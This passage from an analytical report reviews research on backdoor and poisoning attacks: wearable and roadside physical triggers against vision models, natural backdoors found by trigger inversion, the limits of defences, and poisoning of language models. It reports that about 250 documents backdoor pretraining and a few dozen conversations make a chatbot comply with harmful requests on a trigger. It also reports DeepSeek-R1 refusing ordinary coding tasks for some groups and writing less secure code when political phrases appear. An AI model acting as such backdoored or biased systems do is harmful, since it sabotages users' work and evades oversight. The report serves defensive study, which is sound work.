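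The earrings failed as triggers because people wear them away from the center of the face. When Wenger, Passanati and colleagues digitally moved the earring to the middle of the face, its success rate on VGG16 rose to 99%. When they moved the bandana and sunglasses down to the neck, success fell to 72% for the bandana and 81% for the sunglasses. Heat maps of the network's attention showed that it relied on the central features of the face. The retraining changed only the last layers, so the network may have had little chance to learn to use other features.

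Triggers away from the face sometimes worked. On DenseNet, sunglasses at the neck succeeded 100% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 82%. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues think that in such cases the model associates other facial features in the poisoned pictures with the target, and so misidentifies people who are not wearing the trigger.

An important weakness of the main test is that its pictures show the same ten people and come from the same collection as the training pictures. A smaller test used new videos of volunteers in a different setting, and the bandana still triggered the backdoor 95% of the time. The attack also survived added blur, compression and noise, especially with the two largest objects, the bandana and the sunglasses.

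In another test, the attacker could poison pictures of only 10 of the 75 people in the training set. The sunglasses still worked 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

### Innocent objects that set off the backdoor

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues also photographed people in 26 ordinary accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among the most frequent triggers. Accessories set off the sunglasses backdoor 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever set it off.

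The sunglasses backdoor was selective largely because three of the ten volunteers happened to wear eyeglasses in their clean pictures, which gave the model correctly labelled examples of people in glasses. After Wenger, Passanati and colleagues removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time.

False activations could expose the attack. Suppose a camera at an office door sees 1,000 people a day, 50 of them wear a hat or headband, and half of those 50 set off the bandana backdoor. The system would then mistake 25 people a day for the same employee. An attacker can reduce false activations by adding correctly labelled pictures of similar objects to the training data. Adding pictures of five other bandanas greatly reduced them for the bandana backdoor but did not eliminate them.

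### Ready-made triggers in public image collections

The face pictures took months to collect. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, the published version of their *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, avoided this work by searching two public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that already appear together. Their search has five steps:

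1. List every object in every picture. Open Images comes with such lists. ImageNet names only one object per picture, so they used another model's output to find the rest. In a check of 20 pictures, this added 14 wrong objects and missed 16 real ones.
2. Draw a graph in which each kind of object is a point, and connect two points if the objects appear together in at least 15 pictures.
3. Rank the points by centrality, a measure of how well connected they are. The simplest version counts a point's connections. A highly ranked object, such as jeans, appears with many other objects and could therefore be a trigger for many classes.
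4. Among the objects connected to a possible trigger, find a large group whose members seldom appear with one another. If guitars and motorcycles often shared a picture, the model might associate motorcycles with the target instead of jeans. Finding the largest possible group would take too long, so the search settles for an approximation.
5. Keep the set if it has at least five classes, each with at least 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it. Discard people and body parts as triggers, because they appear by accident too often.

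Between 3 and 15 triggers in ImageNet and between 2 and 9 in Open Images passed these filters, depending on the centrality measure. These triggers include doormats, plastic bags, wheels and chairs.

Attacks with these triggers worked less well than those with worn objects. In ten-class datasets with 20% of the training data poisoned, the average success rate was 68% on Open Images and 58% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72% on Open Images and from 81% to 70% on ImageNet. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the loss on Open Images small, but a customer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice it. In a similar test by Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, a bright yellow sticker on household objects had a success rate of 84%.

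The named object may not always be the real trigger. A picture of jeans usually shows a person wearing them, so a model might respond to the person. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that led the model to choose the target class. For the jeans trigger in Open Images, these regions included some part of the jeans in only 41% of the pictures tested. The figure was 28% for wheels and 83% for chairs. If the model is partly responding to something else, an attacker cannot be sure that bringing jeans to a new scene will work, and a defender who looks for jeans may miss the real trigger.

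### Traffic cones and lane detection

A lane detector finds the lane markings in pictures from a car's front camera so the car can follow them. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones in the next lane as their trigger, one upright and one on its side. They pasted the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training pictures in a public road dataset and changed the lane lines in those pictures to point the wrong way.

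Han and colleagues measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one, because lane detectors do not choose between classes. The cones shifted the prediction by an average of 18.5 to 25.7 degrees in the four backdoored models, while the clean models were off by at most 3.1 degrees on the same images. Poisoning 20 images, or about 0.6% of the training set, was almost as effective as poisoning 100.

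These averages come from 50 test pictures with pasted cones. Han and colleagues also drove two real vehicles past real cones, in a car park and on a road. One vehicle turned left where the lane turned right and hit roadside trees. They present these drives as examples and give no success rate, so the drives show only that the attack can work with real cones.

They searched common traffic datasets and found no two cones arranged like their trigger. However, their main tests compare clean pictures with the same pictures plus the trigger, so the tests do not show how the model behaves near an ordinary row of cones at roadworks.

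*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) tested the attack on 100 photographs of real cones, and it worked in 57% of them. The photographs showed two kinds of cone on four closed roads, by day and night. The success rate was lower than in simulation, and with so few photographs its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Using software to add rain, blur or partial covering reduced the rate to between 45% and 49%. Results on single photographs also don't establish what a moving car would do, because its software receives a stream of pictures and might smooth out occasional errors.

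Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, attribute the weakness of earlier attacks in moving scenes to changes in viewpoint, weather and light. They used shapeless, mud-like spots as the trigger so that its exact outline would not matter. On average, their attack's success rate was 25 percentage points higher than that of the other attacks they tested.

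### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

An object detector draws a box around each person or thing it recognises in a picture. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) trained detectors to draw no box around anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. They had bought the shirt online for about \$3.50. They added about 500 pictures to the training data, roughly 3% of the total. In these pictures, everyone had a box except the person in the shirt.

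They then filmed 19 videos in places such as a meeting room, a car park entrance, a canteen and a crowded basketball court. The people who wore the shirt in the main test did not appear in the training pictures. Three detectors missed the wearer in 83% to 100% of the frames, depending on the video, with most videos at or near 100%. When the wearer turned around and the bear was out of sight, the detectors found the person again.

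Videos of real objects are much better evidence than pasted pictures, but the paper's total of about 11,800 frames overstates the sample size. The main test has 17 videos that last a total of 190 seconds. At 60 frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the number of independent trials is closer to 17 than to 11,000. Ma and colleagues also added 50 training pictures with poor light or long distances to improve the attack in those conditions. *CIS-BA* (2025), a later paper on object detection, notes that the T-shirt studies needed many real photographs and extra samples from scenes where the attack had performed poorly. The high success rates therefore show what an attacker can achieve with some tuning.

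Ma and colleagues checked for false activation with the same shirt in four other colours, two of which were not in the training data. The detectors still detected the people wearing them. This shows that the bear alone was not enough to activate the backdoor, but a full check would also need blue shirts with other pictures.

For one detector, Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies them, the attack's success depended heavily on how much the attacker controlled. When Ma and colleagues only poisoned the training data, the shirt usually hid its wearer in less than 5% of frames. The average rose to as much as 94% when they also changed the training procedure.

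The amount of poisoned data needed also varies widely. With a printed T-shirt as the trigger, *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports a success rate of 90% with half of the training data poisoned and 58% with 1% poisoned. *TransCAB* (2022) reports a success rate of more than 90% against four detectors with 0.14% poisoned. Its demonstration on Faster R-CNN made the detector mistake the wearer for another object, which may be easier than making it miss the wearer entirely.

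### Pasted objects in place of photographs

Many experiments paste objects into images digitally because photographs of real objects take so long to collect. Training on these images is realistic, since an attacker could poison a dataset with them, but testing on them gives weaker evidence because it leaves out the changes in angle, light and distance that make a physical attack difficult.

In a realistic version of the attack, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed the sunglasses and bandana against a blank background, pasted the images onto faces in the training pictures, and tested the model on people wearing the real objects. The real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones.

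This may not hold for every kind of trigger. *BadDet+* (2026) cites work by Doan and colleagues (2024), who found that attacks on object detectors with synthetic triggers carry over poorly to real objects such as traffic signs. They improved the results by using images of physical triggers in training. The difference may arise because a photograph of real sunglasses preserves their texture and shading, while a computer-made pattern may look different once printed and placed outdoors. Faces in front of a phone camera also vary less in size and angle than signs beside a road.

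Recent attacks are designed to handle this variation. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger for an object detector and varies the mug's viewpoint, position and size in the training pictures. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which attacks models that link pictures with text, includes a test with printed stickers on more than ten kinds of real object.

### Why many detectors find little

Neural Cleanse relies on triggers being unusually small. A bandana covers much of the face, so the smallest change that imitates it may not be small enough to detect. This fits the finding that Neural Cleanse detected the dots in 60% of models but never detected the bandana. But it also missed both tattoos, which are about the size of the earrings, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

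STRIP works only if the trigger stays visible when other pictures are superimposed on it. A bright square stays visible, but a real object fades into the mixture, so the prediction varies as it would for a clean picture.

Two other defences, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, look for poisoned training pictures that produce unusual activity inside the network. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues found that faces with and without the trigger produced similar activity, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. They suggest that a network trained on real pictures may already represent objects like the triggers. Activation Clustering caught only 41% to 54% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones. Spectral Signatures caught 41% to 45% of the poisoned pictures, and removing the pictures it flagged and retraining lowered attack success by less than 2%.

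Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried the same four defences on triggers from public collections. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 16% of models, while Activation Clustering caught about 10% of the poisoned pictures and STRIP caught 4%. Spectral Signatures caught 65%, but removing the pictures it flagged lowered attack success by only 4% on average, because the remaining poisoned pictures were enough for the model to learn the backdoor.

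Neural Cleanse and STRIP cannot be applied to lane detection because both need a model that chooses between classes. Han and colleagues instead tried removing the least active neurons and retraining. Removing a few left the backdoor intact, and removing more ruined the model's performance on clean images too.

### What a defender can still do

A defender with the training data can look for labels that do not match the pictures, and the co-occurrence search could show where to look. Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 250 clean pictures each, and an attacker adds 625 pictures containing jeans, all labelled "horse". Jeans then appear in 71% of the pictures labelled "horse" and, if the clean pictures contain none, in no other class. This would stand out in a table of objects and labels. A clean dataset could also link horses with jeans, because riders wear them, but an inspector who opened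 the attacker's pictures would find guitars and skateboards labelled as horses.

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using their search to find misleading correlations in datasets, but they did not test it as a defence. They consider it impractical for people to check every label in a large dataset. A co-occurrence table would reduce the number of pictures to check, though it would reveal much less if the attacker had poisoned only 0.14% of the data. The table could also reveal correlations that nobody planted but might still mislead a model.

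Inspectors also need to check the pictures after the training software shrinks them. Han and colleagues and *TransCAB* both describe poisoned pictures that look normal and have correct annotations at full size but change when they are shrunk. A person who checks the shrunken versions might notice the change. An existing automatic detector for this kind of manipulation did not catch the pictures in *TransCAB*.

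A defender who has only the finished model can test it with everyday objects. Hats and headbands set off the bandana backdoor so often that a tester who tried ordinary accessories would probably have noticed something wrong. The test would be less reliable if the attacker had added correctly labelled pictures of similar objects to the training data. Raj, Pal and Arora (2021), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, automate a similar idea by searching for a trigger among a fixed set of wearable accessories. Their method needs no poisoned pictures, but an attacker could choose an object outside the set.

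Heat maps can help locate the trigger once a suspicious picture arrives. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the heat-map part of a defence called SentiNet, and it highlighted some part of the trigger in 57% of triggered pictures. This was a best case, because they supplied the triggered pictures and the target class. They expect SentiNet's usual steps for finding these to work less well, because its designers assumed small triggers, while a trigger such as a chain-link fence can fill the whole picture.

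Restricting who contributes data and who runs the training can also help, but the evidence is mixed. Limiting the attacker to 10 of 75 people weakened the tape and dot triggers but had almost no effect on the sunglasses or bandana. A cap on each contributor's share of the data would have to be very low to stop the lane attack, which needed only 20 pictures. Keeping control of training made the biggest difference in the T-shirt experiments on Faster R-CNN, where poisoned data alone usually failed to hide the wearer.

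## Trigger-like weaknesses measured in models nobody tampered with

Controlling who supplies the data and who runs the training does not help if weaknesses also arise without tampering. Tao and colleagues, whose definition of a natural backdoor this report uses, took 20 published types of planted backdoor, eleven for images and nine for text. They looked for natural counterparts in 56 models from public sites: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled software. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

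### How the search works

The search is a form of trigger inversion. The searcher chooses a target class $t$, a template $g_\theta$ for the trigger and a limit $\beta$ on its size. A computer then adjusts the template's settings $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L\bigl(f(g_\theta(x)),\,t\bigr) + \lambda k\left(\frac{D(g_\theta(x),\,x)}{\beta}\right)^{b}\right].$$

The loss $L$ is small when the model $f$ puts the altered input in the target class. $D$ measures how much the trigger changes the input, and $\lambda$, $k$ and $b$ are constants. Because $b$ is greater than 1, the penalty rises steeply with size. If $b$ were 10, the penalty at twice the limit would be about a thousand times the penalty at the limit.

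One template replaces or blends pixels with a pattern. The other passes the whole picture through an encoder, a small adjustable layer and a decoder, which suits changes such as photo filters. Tao and colleagues used four measures of trigger size: the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean distance, the largest change to any pixel, and the distance between features computed by a separate network. For most trigger types, the search needed 100 pictures from CIFAR-10 or 300 from ImageNet. The team tested each trigger on many more pictures and counted it only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart.

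### What they found

The table gives results for 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the trigger had to send pictures of any class to one target.

| Planted attack | What the trigger changes | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small fixed area | 88% | 76–96% |
| Dynamic | A patch that varies with the picture | 84% | 59–98% |
| Input-aware | A few pixels, chosen for each picture | 58% | 37–82% |
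| Composite | Half the picture | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 32% | 19–46% |
| Invisible | Faint noise everywhere | 96% | 73–100% |
| Blend | A semi-transparent overlay | 86% | 61–100% |
| Reflection | A simulated reflection in glass | 80% | 60–92% |
| SIG | Faint stripes | 69% | 39–86% |
| Filter | A photo filter | 68% | 30–94% |
| DFST | Sunrise-like colouring | 90% | 74–98% |

These figures are on the high side because Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes per model and reported the best one. The composite result is also little evidence of hidden weaknesses, because the definition requires that a person would still see a car, and a person might call a car picture an aeroplane if half of it shows one. The patch result is more worrying. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made one ImageNet classifier assign 94% of the validation pictures to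 the target class. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues compared it with covered 4.6% of the picture.

WaNet was the exception: Tao and colleagues conclude that it has no natural counterpart because its very specific twisting of lines does not occur in real pictures. They also found a weakness that matched none of the planted attacks. Small changes to a picture's frequencies, which look like raindrops or water waves, fooled 20 models with an average success rate of 89%.

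Adding a single word flipped one text classifier's label on 85% of film reviews, and adding four words flipped more than 94% in three others. The searches covered only added words, so they do not show whether backdoors triggered by rephrasing whole sentences have a natural counterpart. In the two software models, adding five instructions gave a success rate above 80%.

### Where the weaknesses come from

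Tao and colleagues consider the training data the main cause of these weaknesses. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once and tried them on five others with different designs. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time. They suspect that the models learn similar low-level features that happen to correlate with a class in the training pictures.

This experiment fits their explanation but does not show that the data caused the weakness. All eight models learned from the same pictures, so the test could not show whether different pictures would have removed it. All eight were also convolutional networks, which process pictures in broadly similar ways. Triggers built on one family of networks usually worked better on that family than on others, so design has some influence.

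Tao and colleagues also retrained one network from scratch with different settings. A smaller batch size, meaning fewer pictures per training step, lowered the success of the old triggers by around 20%, but the triggers still worked at least about half the time. Because the researchers did this training themselves, the result is good evidence that the weaknesses did not depend on tampering by whoever published the original model. It is weaker evidence about how to prevent the weaknesses, because the researchers tested old triggers on new models, and a new model that resists an old trigger may have others of its own.

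### Can anyone tell a trigger from a feature?

If training on untampered data produces rules like these, a defender may be unable to tell from a dataset whether somebody planted a trigger in it. Khaddaj and colleagues claim that nobody can do so without further assumptions, but they support this with examples rather than a theorem. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared. In another, adding a small tennis ball to a picture made a model trained on unaltered data predict "tennis ball".

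The hats are a stronger example than the tennis ball, because a picture with a tennis ball in it does show a tennis ball. Suppose an attacker put the cats in hats in one dataset, while another dataset has exactly the same pictures because some cat owners like hats. Any test that uses only the pictures and labels must give the same answer for both datasets, so it will be wrong about one of them.

A defender may have information beyond the dataset itself. Upload records might show that one account contributed all the pictures with hats, and a second collection of cat pictures might contain no hats. Many triggers are also much less likely than hats to occur naturally. A defender can reasonably assume that honest photographers do not produce hundreds of pictures with the same checkerboard in the same corner. The argument therefore rules out a universal detector that works from the data alone,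 but not detectors for particular kinds of trigger.

### The strongest feature

To make precise their assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, Khaddaj and colleagues first define strength. A feature $\phi$ is anything that a training example either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average margin on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it. The margin is the score for the labelled class minus the highest score for any other class. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

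$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

The assumption is that if $p$ training examples contain the trigger, the trigger's strength at a set fraction of $p$ is greater than that of any other feature found in $p$ examples.

To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 in each of eight attack settings. From these they estimated how much each training picture helps or hurts the prediction for every other picture. Poisoned pictures help one another strongly because a model learns the same rule from each. If the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, the group of $p$ pictures that help one another most is exactly the poisoned set. Finding that group is computationally infeasible in general, so they used an approximate search, which the guarantee does not cover.

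In seven of the eight settings, the estimated strength separated poisoned pictures from clean ones with a score of at least 97%, where guessing would score 50%. In the eighth, the score was 61%. The attacker in that setting had poisoned 2,500 pictures, or 5% of the data, so a random half still contained about 1,250. That was more than enough for a model to learn the trigger, so one more poisoned picture made no difference. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the score rose to 99%.

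This failure exposes a gap in their justification. They reason that a successful attack must raise the model's output somewhere between zero and $p$ poisoned pictures, so the trigger must be strong at some point in that range. But the method examines only one point, where the trigger may be weak. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which pictures they had poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know.

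The method worked well as a defence in these tests. After the models were retrained without the 10% of pictures with the highest scores, or 20% in the setting that had caused trouble, their accuracy on triggered pictures was between 83% and 85% in all eight settings. Before, it had been as low as 11%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The method would also remove pictures from a dataset that nobody had attacked, since some feature is always the strongest. It therefore cannot show that an attack took place. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that an ordinary feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one.

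### Birthday cakes in a public dataset

A possible example of an unplanted trigger comes from CC3M, a dataset in real use that consists of captioned pictures from the web. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used the 2.3 million pairs that were still available to study CLIP. This method trains one network on pictures and another on captions so that matching pairs get similar representations. The trained model classifies a picture by finding the caption that fits it best.

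They ranked the pictures by how isolated their representations were and inspected the top of the list by hand. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the original captions. Others were similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, which appeared 798 times with the same caption and made up about 0.03% of the dataset. In the same paper, a deliberate attack with a small patch needed only 0.01%.

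Huang and colleagues then used trigger inversion to search for a pattern that would make any picture match the cake caption. The pattern they found worked on 92% of ImageNet test pictures in their own model. A second pattern worked on 99% in a public model from the open-source project OpenCLIP. For comparison, they ran the search twice with "great white shark" as the target, and those patterns worked on 45% and 13%.

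The comparison is unfair because the cake search started from a picture of a cake, while the shark searches started from random values. The starting point alone could explain some or all of the difference. A shark search that started from a picture of a shark would have been a better control. The cake search also began by replacing the entire picture and then reduced the replaced area. Its success matters only if the final pattern leaves most of the original picture visible, because a cake caption is correct for a picture that is mostly cake.

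Another difficulty is that the OpenCLIP model was trained on CC12M, a larger collection, while the count of 798 is for CC3M. The repeated cake images do exist, and a rule that ties them to their caption is plausible. Showing that the repetition caused the weakness would require removing the copies, retraining the model and running the same search again.

### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a language model. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

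The test used 50 programming tasks. In the instructions before each task, CrowdStrike varied a phrase, irrelevant to the task, about who the code was for, such as a company based in Taiwan. It ran each task five times with each of 121 variants, which gave 30,250 responses per model. Another language model scored the security of the code. On 85 responses that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

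DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each variant had 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 if the baseline also had 250. If the responses are independent, chance would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. The stronger evidence is that CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several related subjects, including Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement. Random scoring errors would tend to hide such a difference, but a judge that reacted to political words in the code itself could create one.

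The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, it had already written a detailed plan for the task in its visible reasoning.

CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code is an accidental side effect of training. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write such code, and it does not claim that anyone planted a backdoor. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which may then have affected the code it writes. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. The model could also have picked up such associations from ordinary text. Telling these explanations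 apart would require DeepSeek's training records, or a version of the model from before the political training.

A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often had even stronger biases, which may come partly from those answers. Neither model meets the definition of a natural backdoor used by Tao and colleagues, which requires the trigger to change the result for most inputs. Even with the Tibet phrase, nearly three quarters of the answers contained no vulnerable code.

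### What a recovered trigger tells a tester

A trigger-inversion tool cannot distinguish *BadNets*-style backdoors from natural weaknesses, because its search does not depend on how the model acquired the weakness. Finding a trigger shows that the model can be fooled, but a tester needs other evidence to conclude that somebody planted it.

How much the finding should raise suspicion depends on how rare planted backdoors are. Let $\pi$ be the share of models with a planted backdoor, $s$ the chance that the tool finds a trigger in one of them, and $a$ the chance that it finds one in a clean model. Then

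$$\Pr[\text{planted} \mid \text{trigger found}] = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)a}.$$

A hypothetical repository holds 10,000 models, 100 of them with planted backdoors. A tool that finds a trigger in 90% of the backdoored models and 5% of the clean ones flags 90 backdoored models and 495 clean ones, so only 15% of the flagged models have a planted backdoor. If the tool finds a trigger in half of the clean models, it flags 4,950 of them and the share falls to 1.8%. If it finds a trigger in every model, the share is 1%, the same as in the whole repository.

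The last case is plausible, since Tao and colleagues found triggers in all 56 models. *EX-RAY* (2021) proposes a way to distinguish planted triggers from natural features, and Tao and colleagues credit it with finding that natural backdoors cause many false alarms. Running the same tool again will not help much, because these false alarms are real weaknesses that it will probably find again. Ignoring large triggers will not help much either, because a natural trigger can be smaller than a planted one.

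Trying the trigger on other models may be more useful. If it also works on models that other people trained on the same public dataset, the supplier probably did not plant it, though the dataset itself could still be poisoned. A trigger that works on only one model is more suspicious, but it may result from a quirk in that model's training.

### Defined by origin or by effect

Under one definition, a backdoor is a weakness that someone planted deliberately. This matches the everyday meaning of the word and explains why a backdoor is worse than a mistake. A planted backdoor may come with a secret key, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, and it is a reason to distrust everything else from the same supplier. But the definition is hard to apply, because a user who has only the finished model often cannot tell whether a weakness was planted.

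Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by its effect and compare it to a software flaw, which needs fixing whether a programmer left it by accident or on purpose. An attacker who has the model and a few hundred pictures can often find a natural trigger without having tampered with the training. But the definition is very broad. If all 56 ordinary models have a backdoor, a buyer can't choose between them by rejecting backdoored models, and it is more useful to ask how easily an attacker can exploit each one.

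For repair, defining backdoors by their effect seems more useful, because the user needs protection whether or not someone planted the backdoor. But a backdoor's origin can determine which repair works. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, then briefly retrains the model. It can remove a planted backdoor that relies on such neurons, but Tao and colleagues found that it hardly affected natural backdoors. They think this is because natural backdoors use features that the model learned from normal data.

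Hardening, in which the defender repeatedly searches for triggers and retrains the model to resist them, worked better. On one CIFAR-10 model, hardening against patches reduced the success rate of newly found patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. But sunrise-like colouring still worked 73% of the time, compared with 90% before, and composite triggers still worked every time. Hardening against changes in features reduced the success rate of photo filters from 48% to zero, but patches still worked 82% of the time. A defender would have to harden a model against several kinds of trigger, including kinds that nobody has thought to search for.

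Standard adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs, was a poor substitute. On ImageNet, it made natural patches exceed the size limit only at its strongest setting, where accuracy fell from 76% to 56%.

Whether a trigger was planted matters much more for assigning blame. A recovered trigger is weak evidence that a supplier sabotaged the model. An accuser would need other evidence, such as altered training data, unexplained changes to the weights, or messages between the people involved. A supplier can still be at fault without having planted anything. If it searched its own model, found a small patch that defeats it, and sold the model without telling customers, they would face much the same risk as from a planted backdoor.

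## Experiments that poison language models

When researchers poison a model themselves, they know what caused its backdoor and can train a matching model without the poisoned data. With language models, they have mostly used such experiments to study how much poisoned text an attacker needs and whether the backdoor survives later training.

### Differences from image classifiers

Developers usually train an image classifier on one set of labelled pictures, but they train a chatbot in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example conversations. Developers then train it on people's preferences between pairs of answers, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The stages after pretraining, together called post-training, also teach the model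 to refuse harmful requests.

Anyone who can edit a web page might get text into the pretraining data, but the effect of that text has to survive post-training. Poisoning the conversations or preferences used in post-training usually takes an insider, such as a hired annotator, but less training follows that could remove the effect.

The trigger and the attacker's goal can also be more abstract than they are for images. Fendley and colleagues distinguish triggers that are fixed strings from triggers that are properties of a text, such as its sentence structure. They make the same distinction for goals, which can be a certain word in the output or just a negative tone. Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. For example, ordinary users will set off a backdoor that responds to every question about politics.

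A backdoor that overrides refusals shows up only after safety training, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger. To study backdoors during pretraining, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore chose behaviours that are abnormal at any stage, such as writing gibberish.

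### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier experiments measured the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the tokens in most of their tests. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If attackers always needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

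Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the model. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as much text. In each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

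The poisoned documents linked a trigger phrase to random text. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1%. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded and the attack counted as a success.

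With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 or 500 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, which was a very different share of the data for each model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
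| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

An attacker needed at most 250 poisoned documents for the largest model, compared with the roughly 5,400 needed if success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data. The exact threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents and could vary with model size within that range, but the experiment rules out growth in proportion to the data.

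Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have offset the effect of the extra clean text. The additional runs suggest that this is not the whole explanation. At each of the two smallest model sizes, the attack worked about equally well even though the amount of clean text varied fourfold.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the samples. Success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, but the samples were less effective when many of them fell into the same training batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. When they poisoned every sample in a batch, the attack took about four batches of 1,024 samples. The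 figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour with poison spread thinly across batches, and other attacks may need many more samples.

The earlier results of Zhang and colleagues fit the same threshold. They trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, and their gibberish attack clearly worked with 0.001% of the data poisoned, or a million tokens. With 100,000 poisoned tokens, it did not clearly work. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, attacks failed with about 170,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000.

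### Poisoned conversations

The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference. With $n$ samples in total and $\beta$ poisoned ones, they fitted the formula

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

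According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples among 1,000 and 34 among 100,000.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service so that a trigger would make it answer in German. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The formula they fitted to these runs predicts only 32 to 37, so the formulas are better at describing the trend than at predicting exact numbers. They warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula.

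Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues lowered it by a factor of 16 on GPT-3.5, the attack needed 90 poisoned samples instead of 20 to reach 80% success.

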